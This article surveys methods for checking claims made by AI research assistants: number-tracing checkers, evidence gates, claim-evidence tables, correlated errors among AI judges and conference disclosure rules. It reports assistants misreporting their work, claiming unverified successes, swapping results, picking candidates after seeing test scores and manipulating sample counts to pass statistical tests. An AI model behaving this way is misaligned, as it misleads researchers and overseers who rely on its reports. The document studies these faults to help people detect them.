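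In the second step, the reader states a specific, quantitative hypothesis, designs an experiment that could prove it false, records the prediction publicly and runs the experiment. In the third, the reader writes the shortest and clearest account possible, with links to the data, and politely asks for feedback.

A new conversation removes one source of bias, the model's history of encouraging the person. But the second model may share the first one's blind spots, and it can also start to flatter once the conversation shows what the reader wants. The post gives no figures on how often the second model's verdict is right. In the shadow evaluations, the lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting some of the drafts, which is a reason not to stop at the first step, and eggsyntax calls the second step even more important.

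That second step drew the strongest objection. The commenter Charlie Steiner called it the weakest part of the post because it treats science as a fixed series of hoops. He argued that researchers also do science when they make observations without a hypothesis, build instruments, or find a simpler theory that makes the same predictions as the current one, and that one person can propose a hypothesis and leave the experiment to others. Steiner feared that readers would see the standards as a bludgeon, though he granted that meeting them is a good way to convince sceptics because it saves the sceptics work. He would ask everyone to know the state of the field and work hard to make their idea useful to other scientists.

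Eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the rule, arguing that if the post conceded that some good science needs no falsifiable hypothesis, readers who had fooled themselves would decide that their own work was the exception. That is a sensible reason to give this audience strict advice, but not to apply the rule to all research. Steiner seems right that the rule fails as a definition of science.

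### How filters go wrong

Passing a filter for testability doesn't make a claim likely to be true. The questions clear enough for Wu and colleagues to keep include 3,656 that GPT-4o had altered, for example by raising a threshold, so that the correct answer was no. The six models in the study answered only about half of the original and altered questions correctly, so they could barely distinguish true claims from false ones when both were precise. Wang and colleagues likewise describe testability as a prerequisite for a successful experiment, not a predictor of success.

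Authors can also learn to meet a filter's formal requirements without improving their claims. The easiest way to pass a filter against overbroad claims is to claim very little, as the assistants in the shadow evaluations tended to do when a reviewer objected. None of the teams that built these filters trained an assistant to pass one, so nobody knows how much worse the problem would get with such training. One defence is to have someone other than the author write the test before the results exist, as happened with Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

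Filters can also reject good work. A journal that accepted only claims that ARATest could check would have excluded 78% of the claims in the collection, including theorems that mathematicians can verify in other ways. OmniScientist rejects any idea that needs a physical experiment, even if it is testable. These are limits of the tools, and they are harmful only when people assume that a claim is unsupported because a filter couldn't check it.

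The risk is greatest for early ideas, which are often vague because nobody has worked on them yet. Eggsyntax calls exploration vital and asks only that people know which stage they are in. Even so, a reader whose project spanned several fields commented that the post had left them feeling "crushed and humiliated" and warned that it could discourage people with sensible ideas. A hunch that the new schedule is "more robust" is a good enough reason to try doubling the learning rate. A lab can leave such hunches unfiltered in the assistant's notes and apply the filter to any sentence before the assistant reports it as a finding.

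## Tracing a claim to its run, and how independent the checker must be

A claim can be precise, testable and modest in scope but still contain a number from the wrong experiment. To catch the error, someone has to find the run that produced the number.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how common this is in papers that nine AI assistants wrote for the *Into the Unknown* benchmark. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or other numbers that weren't results, 158 matched the right result in the assistant's files, and 53 were unsupported. Six of the unsupported numbers were missing from the files, and the other 47 were there but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. After correcting for how they had picked the sample, the team estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way.

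The benchmark's own AI judge had found a similar pattern. Submissions failed 52% of the criteria on whether the paper's description matched the code, but only 1% of the criteria on hard-coded results. Mostly, the assistants had done the work and then described it wrongly. The evidence comes from one benchmark, and both annotators belonged to the research team. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled, but four of those agreements came only after one annotator corrected labels that broke the written rules.

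### Finding the right source

Searching the assistant's files for each reported number accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers in this sample. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately altered real figures by adding seven to the last decimal place, 88% of the altered values still matched a number in the files, because the files hold so many numbers.

Their checker therefore compares words as well as values. For each number in a paper, it collects the words around it, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table. It then looks for matching values in the result files, ignoring the assistant's own prose and code, and collects the words attached to each match, such as its label and file name. If C is the set of words around the reported number and E the set attached to a match, the match scores

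s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| · |C|),

where the vertical bars count the words in a set. Suppose the sentence has ten relevant words and the file entry has five. If they share four, there are 11 different words in all, and the score is 4/√(11 × 10), or 0.38. If they share only one, the score is 1/√(14 × 10), or 0.08, which is below the required 0.12.

A second test guards against coincidental matches. The checker repeats the search for ten decoys, nearby values the paper didn't report. For a reported time of 57.3 minutes, the decoys run from 56.3 to 58.3 in steps of 0.2, leaving out 57.3 itself. The checker certifies the reported number only if it scores higher than every decoy. If 57.5 fits the sentence just as well, the files probably contain many similar results with similar labels, and the match is weak evidence.

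In one real case, a paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and certified the number. In another, the reported result was 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the checker did not certify it. The annotators, who couldn't see the checker's verdicts, also judged the first number traceable and the second misattributed.

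Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 (92%) were traceable, but it certified only about 23% of the results in the papers. The team fixed the strict rules before labelling anything, so it could not have tuned them to the labels.

The other 77% may still be correct. In the hand-labelled sample, the checker left 126 results uncertified, and 80 of them were traceable. A reader who treated "not verified" as "false" would discard those 80 along with the 46 untraceable ones. Some traceable results failed because they came from a sentence that reported several results, which lowered the word overlap. Others failed because an irrelevant log line matched better. A person therefore needs to look for the source of an uncertified number. Certification shows only that a number has a source, and the experiment behind it may still be badly designed.

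Checking every number can also change how reliable an assistant looks. The benchmark's judge, which applied only two or three criteria about numbers to each paper, rated Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the checker certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 63% of Sol's. Opus 5.5 may report its headline figures correctly and its other numbers unreliably. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they didn't label enough of its numbers to test it.

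### No evidence, no success

A check can also happen before the assistant reports that it has finished. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system that counts a task as complete only when a program finds the evidence for it. The assistant first writes down which run, files and measurements will prove success. One gate rejects this plan if a field is missing or contains a placeholder such as "TBD". After the run, a second gate queries MLflow, software that keeps records of experiments, to confirm that the run exists and finished and that the files named in the plan are there. It also checks that any measurements the plan requires fall within the stated ranges.

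Chen tested the system on eight small tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Without the gates, the assistant claimed success on all eight, but the evidence check verified none of them. With both gates, seven tasks passed, and the first gate blocked the eighth because its plan contained placeholders. The gates increased the running time from 24 to 26 minutes, or about 8%.

Chen calls the result without gates "100% hallucination", but logging was optional in that set-up, so the assistant may have done some of the work without recording it. It is also unclear whether both gates are needed to keep out false claims. With only the second gate, two tasks failed, and Chen counts both as hallucinations even though the gate had blocked them. In one, the plan called for eight measurements and the training program logged five. The first gate would have caught this before the run, which would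 have saved time but would not have kept any more false claims out of the final report.

Chen ran each set-up once, reasoning that a record either exists or doesn't. That is true of the gate, but the assistant may behave differently on another run. Like a simple search, the gates also check only that evidence exists, not that it supports the claim. If the assistant logged 57.3 minutes from a finished run on shorter texts, a claim giving that time for the full texts could still pass.

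### From a number to a conclusion

Sometimes the number comes from the right run, but the run tested something other than what the report describes. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *claim drift* for an unresolved mismatch between an accepted claim and its evidence. Claim drift can arise between a cited source and the idea that relies on it, between the idea and the code, or between the experiment and the conclusion.

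Their own research system, XCIENTIST, came close to the second kind. It set out to improve Graph WaveNet, a model that forecasts traffic, by adding corrections to its predictions. Its first version replaced Graph WaveNet instead and did worse, with an average error of 1.723 compared with 1.588. This didn't test the corrections, but a reader who thought it did would have concluded that they do harm. Later versions restored Graph WaveNet and changed only the corrections, and the last one reduced the error to 1.556.

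Another system, The AI Scientist-v2, tried a technique called loss balancing on three heat-flow problems. It concluded that the technique helped slightly on the one-dimensional problem and hurt on the other two, but the logs show the opposite.

| Problem | Error with balancing | Error without balancing |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional heat | 0.852 | 0.850 |
| Two-dimensional heat | 1.199 | 1.276 |
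| PINNACLE heat | 1.001 | 1.573 |

The system had swapped the two conditions. A checker that traces numbers would have nothing to trace in a sentence with no numbers, only "helped" or "hurt", so someone has to link the whole claim to the settings of each run.

Wang and colleagues checked 706 links between claims and evidence, from XCIENTIST and three rival systems. An automated audit with a fixed budget left 7% of XCIENTIST's links unverified, compared with 42% to 59% for the other systems. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and more evidence, then re-examined all 198 unverified links. It found support for 135 and a mismatch in 35, and left 28 open. People reviewed 20 links from the audit and changed six labels, all to "supported". Five of those six links had been unverifiable only because the audit lacked a record that the reviewers found.

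So most unverified claims were sound here too. The comparison between systems is less reliable, because the team audited its own system alongside competing ones, and each system had made different claims.

### What a second checker adds

All these checks let some bad claims through. A natural remedy is to add a second checker and accept a claim only if both accept it. If each checker misses 30% of bad claims and their errors are independent, both miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If they miss the same claims, 30% still get through.

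The stricter rule also loses good claims. If each checker wrongly rejects 10% of them, two independent checkers both accept 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so the pair rejects 19%, compared with 10% if the checkers are identical.

Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Let m be the share of bad claims that each checker misses, and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. The share that both miss is then

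m² + ρm(1 − m).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured ρ for AI judges picking the better of two replies. It averaged 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models and 0.56 among three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). The table applies these correlations to the invented checkers.

| Correlation between errors | Bad claims that both miss | Good claims that at least one rejects |
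|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9% | 19% |
| 0.21 (small open models) | 13% | 17% |
| 0.56 (leading models) | 21% | 14% |
| 1 (identical) | 30% | 10% |

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims, 200 of them bad, and a checker accepts 780, including 60 bad ones (7.7%). Requiring a second checker to accept each claim too would cut the share of bad claims to 2.7% if the two checkers' errors were independent, but only to 5.7% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The second checker is still worth having, but a reader who assumed independence would underestimate the share of bad claims by about half.

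### How alike AI judges are

Choosing models from different companies doesn't seem to make their errors independent. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

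A very independent checker can still be too inaccurate to help. Pairing a leading model with a small open one brought the correlation down to 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A majority vote among the three leading models was right in 93.3% of cases, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11 large and small models.

Correlated errors also make a unanimous verdict less impressive. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows or contradicts. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. A standard formula turns n judges with an average error correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

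n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel on one dataset and better on two others. People disagree on some of the questions, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

A panel sometimes outperforms its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel judging labels on products in online shops did so with 21 combinations of models and instructions, even though the formula reduces these to about 2.6 independent votes. Changing the model helped more than changing the instructions, since errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

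These are quick judgments about short texts, and auditing a research project is a different job. The best evidence on auditing comes from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who had a second AI judge assess 30 *Into the Unknown* submissions with the same instructions and marking scheme as the first. The original judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed six of the 30 for integrity, while the second, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 12. Only five submissions passed both judges, and 13 passed at least one, so the number of "honest" papers could be 5, 6, 12 or 13, depending on which judge is used or how their verdicts are combined.

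Each judge gave nearly the same answers when it regraded a submission, so rerunning either one would not have revealed the problem. Nobody has determined which judge was more accurate. The two also ran in different software, which may explain part of the gap. Both ranked the developers in the same order, with OpenAI's assistants first, Anthropic's second and the open models last. A ranking may therefore be safer to rely on than a pass rate.

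AI reviewers can also cause many changes without bringing analyses closer to agreement, as happened with the 150 market analyses in Gao and Xiao's experiment. After the review, 42% of the assistants changed the name of their measure and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a percentage point a year, but about as many moved away from the middle estimate as towards it. Revision after AI review is therefore no evidence that analysts have converged. The lack of agreement doesn't show that the reviewers missed errors, since conflicting answers were sometimes both correct.

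### A program and a model together

Two checkers are more likely to fail on different claims if they work in different ways. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence their annotators had and compared its answers with those of the word-matching program. They used 129 results that had not been used to tune either method. Of these, 94 were traceable and 35 were not.

| Rule | Traceable numbers accepted (of 94) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 35) |
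|---|---|---|
| Program | 51 | 6 |
| Language model | 91 | 11 |
| Both must accept | 51 | 1 |

If the program and the language model had made their errors independently, both would have accepted about two of the same unsupported numbers. They both accepted one, which is close to that. Adding the language model to the program removed five of the six bad certifications and kept every traceable number that the program had certified. These counts are small. The model also saw only the file entries that the program had found for it, so a failure in that search would affect both.

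The language model is more useful for sorting the numbers that the program can't certify. When it called one of those numbers traceable, it was right 80% of the time. That is accurate enough to decide which numbers a person should check first, but not to establish that a number is traceable.

### Agreement about the wrong claim

Even checkers with fully independent errors can mislead if they examine the wrong claim. Eigner and colleagues distinguish an author's claim from the artifact that a tool checks, and argue that agreement between AI systems is never evidence that the artifact matches the claim. Two systems that misread a sentence in the same way will agree with each other and both be wrong about what the author meant.

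If two systems misread sentences in different ways but separately arrive at the same reading, their agreement is some evidence for that reading. But models with similar training may well share their misreadings, so the evidence could be weak, and there is no easy way to tell how weak.

Eigner and colleagues illustrate the problem using the claim that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ, for x of zero or more, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. Their system ran both readings through three mathematical tools. Two refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, and the third was inconclusive on both. More tools would not help, because only the claim's author knows which reading they meant.

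Their framework tries to expose such mismatches before anyone relies on a verdict. The list of claims stays fixed once checking starts, and the AI translates each claim afresh for every tool, so that one bad translation doesn't spread. An auditor turns each artifact back into a plain sentence and compares it with the original claim. The auditor also changes one assumption at a time and repeats the check. For example, if the auditor restored the old learning-rate schedule and the test still showed a 5% gain, the test would not be measuring the new schedule.

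A person makes the decisions that the tools can't. Before the run, they state what the claims mean. Afterwards, they review the readings the system chose, decide what to do about each mismatch, and accept or reject the final verdicts.

This procedure is sensible, but nobody has shown how many errors it catches. Eigner and colleagues tried only the tool stage, on two short claims. In their version, one AI model writes all the translations and would also carry out the audit, so it could make the same misreading every time. They suggest repeating a sample of audits with a different model or a human reviewer.

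### The case for AI checkers

People can't check research as fast as AI assistants produce it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers by hand, while their program went through 14,577. A careful person who catches 95% of the errors they read, but reads only 2% of the claims, will find about 2% of all the errors, while a checker that catches 70% and reads everything will find 70%.

AI checkers are also cheap. In the market experiment, an assistant spent a median of $1.90 and 27 minutes reading its reviews and revising its whole analysis.

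They can also read the entire log, which few human reviewers have time to do. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect methodological flaws in the work of automated research systems. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. That is still far from reliable, but judges who saw only the papers would have lacked the same information even if they all agreed.

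Human checkers are also an imperfect standard. When one annotator in the number-tracing work relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the first labels, a quarter of the labels changed.

The main danger is an error that every AI checker shares, because the claim then passes and nobody examines it. A lab can measure this danger by having a person check a random sample of the claims that passed. If all 59 claims in a random sample are sound, the lab can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the accepted claims are bad. This estimate holds however similar the AI checkers are, provided the person's judgments are correct.

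## What should be published with a reported result

A lab can check a sample of its own claims because it has all the runs, but outside readers have only what the lab publishes. The table lists the minimum a lab should publish for each of the five kinds of claim, with the extra computing time this would take for the learning-rate schedule. The times exclude tuning and assume seven runs per program, which is about enough to detect a three-minute saving in the earlier example.

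| Claim | What it needs | For the schedule | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The artifact, its execution record and a rerun | The changed program, its seed and measurements, and one rerun | 1 hour |
| Comparison | Repeated runs on both sides, equal tuning effort and a count of all runs tried | Seven runs of each program | 14 hours |
| Cause | Ablations | Seven runs with only the new schedule and seven with only the new starting values | 14 hours |
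| Generality | Other data and a second implementation | Both programs on another text collection, then again in different training software | 28 hours |
| Scaling | At least three sizes, and a prediction made before testing a further one | Both programs at 25 and 50 million parameters, then at 200 million | 60 hours |

An author needs only the rows for the claims in the paper. Scaling takes about half of the 117 hours, because each run at 200 million parameters lasts about four hours.

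Publishing the total number of runs takes no extra work, and readers need it to allow for the chance that the reported run was a lucky one. Tuning the baseline as carefully as the new method takes more work, but a badly tuned baseline can account for most of an apparent gain, as it did for many of the optimizers described earlier.

The assistant's single run still justifies only a narrow claim, which its paper could word like this:

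> A 100-million-parameter model reached the target in 57 minutes in the only run of the changed program, which used a new learning-rate schedule and a narrower range of starting values. One run of the original program took 60 minutes.

If a reported result came from the only run, it can't be a lucky pick from several, but readers need the execution record to check that there was only one.

### A rule fixed before the runs

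Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, describes a comparison rule that other labs could copy. The company gave 18 models the same task of training a language model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. It made 153 runs, the longest lasting more than eight days.

In Prime Intellect's runs, an assistant claims a record by running a command that trains its program eight times, on seeds it can't change, and saves the exact code with all eight losses. A separate program accepts the claim only if the average loss is below 3.27859. If a method's true average were exactly 3.28, it would pass by luck about once in a thousand tries. Prime Intellect added these restrictions because assistants in earlier runs had manipulated the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

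The rule also changed the baseline. The public contest had accepted the starting program at 3,250 steps, but under Prime Intellect's rule it needed 3,290. The best program from one model, Kimi K2.7, needed 3,240 steps, which is 50 fewer than the retested baseline but only 10 fewer than the published one. A lab that adopts a new test therefore has to retest the old method with it.

The human record of 2,600 steps is less certain, because it was still a pending claim in the public contest and Prime Intellect doesn't report retesting it. That uncertainty carries over to the company's figures for how much of the gap to the record each model closed.

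Fixed seeds stop an assistant from searching for lucky seeds, but an assistant that submits many similar programs could still end up with one that happens to suit those eight seeds. Programs can also pass by chance. If an assistant submitted a hundred programs whose true average was exactly 3.28, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one passed. A final test on new seeds, used only once, would guard against both problems.

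Prime Intellect also published its rule for choosing which run to report. For most models, it started at least three runs, compared them after about 24 hours and continued the most promising one. It also measured the noise between runs, and found that two runs with the same model and software differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours. The best results from Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were 2,920 and 2,930 steps, so their order could easily be due to chance. Claude Fable 5 has a much larger lead, with a best result of 2,726 steps.

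### What to add when an assistant did the work

Anyone with the right program and texts can try to repeat the 57-minute result, whichever model wrote the program. If the report also includes the claim that the assistant found the schedule by itself in a day, readers need the exact model version, the prompts and the budget to check it.

A report should give a model's exact version as well as its name, because a company can change the model behind the name. Creadore (2026), in *From Proposal to Verified Effect*, recommends that reports on AI assistants identify the exact model, prompts, budgets, tasks, times, scoring programs and raw results. The paper describes tests of Praxa, software that controls which actions an assistant may carry out. Creadore's own records don't identify the exact model. They give the name under which a service offered it but no fixed version, so nobody can prove which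 version ran.

A report should include the prompts because they can push an assistant towards a conclusion, as they did when Bertran and colleagues strongly encouraged assistants to support a hypothesis. It should also include the budget, which can change the result. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps after 8.7 days, but its best after 24 hours was 3,010. Reporting only the 2,726 figure would make the model look much faster at research than it was.

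Failed runs show how much selection lies behind a success. Creadore reports that a new way of coordinating assistants completed the same tasks as the old one with 37% fewer tokens, and discloses that this was the fifth attempt. Of the four earlier attempts, two left no public results, one ended with the old version still preferred, and one missed the required quality. Because the system changed between attempts, Creadore calls the result development evidence rather than confirmation, but a reader who saw only the fifth attempt would have taken it for a fresh test.

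Raw records also let authors find their own mistakes. An early summary of another Praxa test listed 13 rounds of verification because it had kept only one record per task. Creadore counted the rounds in all 36 trials and found 42.

### How much the logs help

Luo and colleagues looked for four failure modes in two paper-writing systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. They used an invented classification task so that neither system could have seen the answers.

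The first failure mode is choosing easy benchmarks. When The AI Scientist-v2 could see the best existing score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were.

The second is data leakage, in which information from the test gets into training. Neither system did this, but both sometimes tested on part of the data, or on data they had made up, without mentioning it in the paper. The third is misuse of metrics. The order in which the instructions listed two equally good metrics affected which ones Agent Laboratory reported, but neither system chose metrics because they made its results look better.

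The fourth is selection after seeing the results, for which the evidence was strongest. In the experiment with swapped scores, The AI Scientist-v2 chose the candidate with the worst training results and the best test score in 49% of trials. It never chose that candidate when the scores were in their original order.

A language model detected such faults much better when it had the logs and code as well as the paper. The improvement was largest for data leakage.

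| Fault | Correct with the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the results | 53.5% | 70.0% |

These figures may not hold for faults that arise naturally. The team created some of the examples by hand, for instance by changing the code so that the training data included the test set and then editing the logs to match. The detector was also a 2025 model, and newer ones may do better.

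Even with the logs, the detector wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects and caught 78% of faulty ones. If one project in ten had a particular fault, only about 22% of its flags for that fault would be correct. Logs make an audit possible, but someone still has to check what the detector flags. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code for research that AI systems carry out on their own.

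### A map from each claim to its evidence

A large archive of logs is of little use if readers can't tell which logs support which claim. Creadore recommends a claim-evidence matrix. In Praxa's matrix, each row is one part of the project, and the columns are kinds of evidence, from written specifications through software tests and controlled experiments to results in real use. Each mark applies to a named version, and evidence for one part doesn't count towards another.

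The Praxa results show why that rule is useful. The software passed all 1,027 of its unit tests, which readers could mistake for evidence that it makes assistants more reliable. In an experiment on that question, assistants with and without an added reliability layer each completed 17 of 36 trials, and those with the layer used 37% more input tokens. The unit tests and the experiment belong in different rows because they measure different things.

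Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, add a column for what would defeat each claim. A table of this kind for the learning-rate schedule might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The changed program once reached the target in 57 minutes | The program and the run's log | A log that shows a different time or different texts | Supported |
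| It is faster on average | One run of each program | Repeated runs with no difference in the averages | Not measured |
| The schedule caused the saving | None | The same saving from the starting values alone | Not measured |
| The saving persists in larger models | None | No saving at 200 million parameters | Not measured |

The PAC-2026 protocol has six requirements, covering evidence, runs and artifacts, disclosure of measurements, human approval, the version that readers see, and later corrections. Each check returns a pass, a fail or "cannot verify", and a claim is ready to publish only when all six pass. The protocol accepts "not measured" as an entry because it honestly records what nobody has done, but the entry doesn't count as a measurement, and success elsewhere can't make up for the missing one.

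Approval applies to one exact version of a claim. Suppose the researcher approves the long sentence about the single run, and the assistant then shortens it to "our schedule makes training 5% faster" to fit the abstract. The evidence and approval were for the original claim, and the shortened sentence makes a different one. Under PAC-2026, the researcher would have to approve the new wording, and every check would have to pass again.

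Tiltack and colleagues tested the rules on formal models of the publishing process, and all 76 deliberately unsafe set-ups produced the expected violations. They haven't tested whether the protocol helps real authors or readers. Tiltack expects to join the company that implemented the wider framework. The claim-evidence table is simple enough to adopt without waiting for such a test, but the full protocol requires much more of authors and its benefits are still unknown.

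### When the claim is that an assistant discovered something

AI companies often claim that an assistant's research led to a discovery, a claim the table for the schedule leaves out. A good result doesn't establish this, because the model might have reached it from what it already knew. In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, Ning and colleagues propose the Discovery Certification Protocol, which tests the claim in three stages, called gates. The researcher registers the model, budget, information and scoring rules before the run begins.

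Gate 1 checks that the result beats a baseline by a set margin on sealed data. Gate 2 gives fresh copies of the assistant the same starting information and budget, along with any web pages the original saw, but withholds the original's experiments and any new measurements. If a copy still reaches nearly the same score, the research wasn't necessary for the result. Gate 3 restarts the assistant many times from a saved point, giving it real experimental results in some runs and uninformative messages in others, to measure how much the results helped.

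The team tried this on two public datasets, one about yacht hulls and one about radar signals. In each case, none of 96 fresh attempts matched the original. At 99% confidence, that puts the chance of success in a single attempt below

1 − 0.01^(1/96) = 4.7%.

This is weaker evidence of discovery than it looks. The assistant had to fill in a table of 16 results, two of which were public. The original run could measure eight of the other 14, and the evaluator entered those eight directly. The fresh copies had to guess all 14, so it would have been surprising if they had matched the original run. Gate 3 was inconclusive for both datasets.

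The protocol usefully separates questions that a single score mixes together. If a fresh assistant proposed the same learning-rate schedule without running any experiments, the schedule would be just as useful, but the claim that experiments led to it would be wrong. Ning and colleagues also recommend publishing how often new runs reach the same result, so that readers can judge the research process as well as the product. They carried out all the audits themselves and issued no formal certificates, which would require an independent authority.

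### What conferences ask for

Conferences have mostly responded to AI-assisted research with disclosure rules. For its 2027 conference, ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, requires authors to describe their use of language models on the submission form and in a section of the paper that doesn't count towards the page limit. It also lists common research tasks and states whether authors must disclose AI use for each. ICLR strongly encourages a reproducibility statement but doesn't require one. In its policy for the 2026 conference, it had already warned that language models can invent facts.

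NeurIPS (2026) requires a checklist that covers reproducibility, and expects authors to provide enough information for others to reproduce the results. It encourages authors to submit code but doesn't require it. It also asks about computing resources, though reviewers don't use the answers. Authors can submit failed experiments as negative results, but the conference sets a high bar for such papers.

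The rules also depend on the kind of paper. In 2025, NeurIPS let authors use any suitable tool but asked them to describe a language model's role in the method if that role was important. For position papers, which argue for a point of view, NeurIPS (2026) requires the writing to be substantially human and allows AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes.

Disclosing that an assistant ran the experiments is useful, but a sceptical reader still doesn't know how many it ran or how it picked the one in the paper. A conference could add both questions to its form, and honest authors could answer them with almost no extra work.

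The program and a compressed text log would probably fit within the 100 megabytes of supplementary material that NeurIPS accepts. The trained model in the running example would take about 200 megabytes, at two bytes per parameter, so it would have to be stored elsewhere.

### Secrecy and the limits of rerunning

Some records can't be made public. Creadore withheld passwords, customer data, private prompts and full transcripts, so outsiders can't reassess every trial. One compromise is to show such records to reviewers in confidence, as NeurIPS already does with code.

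A lab can also publish a digest of a file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. A reviewer who later gets the file can check that it matches the published digest. But as Tiltack and colleagues point out, a digest doesn't show that the contents are true. If a claim depends on a file that nobody outside the lab can examine, readers have to take the lab's word for it.

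An exact repeat may be impossible even with every file. Prime Intellect notes that the same program with the same seed gives slightly different losses, because the processors aren't fully deterministic. Tiltack and colleagues distinguish three cases. Some results can be replayed exactly. For others, new runs should give a similar spread of results. In the remaining cases, such as when an assistant depended on a commercial model that has since changed, a lab can only preserve the original output for inspection. A report should state which case applies and how close a repeat must be to count as a match.

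A flawed method can also give the same result every time, so, as Tiltack and colleagues write, "reproducibility does not establish scientific validity". If the assistant spent an evening tuning its new schedule and no time on the old one, the comparison is unfair, but everyone who reruns the two programs will find the same three-minute gap. Rerunning the experiment in the automated paper that reported 71% after testing on part of its data would probably give 71% again. Rerunning is a good way to catch invented results and broken code, but someone has to read the method to find a bad comparison.

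Writing the code again from the paper's description is a stronger check because it doesn't carry over the original program's mistakes. This used to take too long to do routinely, but AI assistants are making it much faster and cheaper. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues gave assistants the data and a description of the methods from 48 papers in economics and political science, but not the original code or results. Depending on the assistant, the average cost per paper ranged from $0.93 to $7.54 and the average time from 8 to 35 minutes.

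Each assistant had to recalculate the papers' regression coefficients, which measure how strongly one quantity is associated with another. Depending on the assistant, 78% to 91% of the coefficients it produced had the same sign as the original, while always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. For the best assistant, over 80% of those it produced also fell within the original's 95% confidence interval. But it produced only 81% of the coefficients, so it got the sign right for about 74% of the full set.

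Human checkers had already confirmed that all 48 papers were reproducible, so the experiment didn't test how well assistants would recognise a paper that isn't. It shows that one failed attempt is weak evidence against a paper. When Kohler and colleagues repeated the work on 20 papers, about half of the coefficients differed significantly between two runs of the same assistant.

Mismatches most often occurred because the paper left out something the original code did. One paper didn't explain which number in its data stood for Democrats, and one of the assistants guessed wrong. An author could use the same method before publication by giving a fresh assistant the data and the written description and seeing where it has to guess. For the learning-rate schedule, it might have to guess whether the 57 minutes includes loading the texts.
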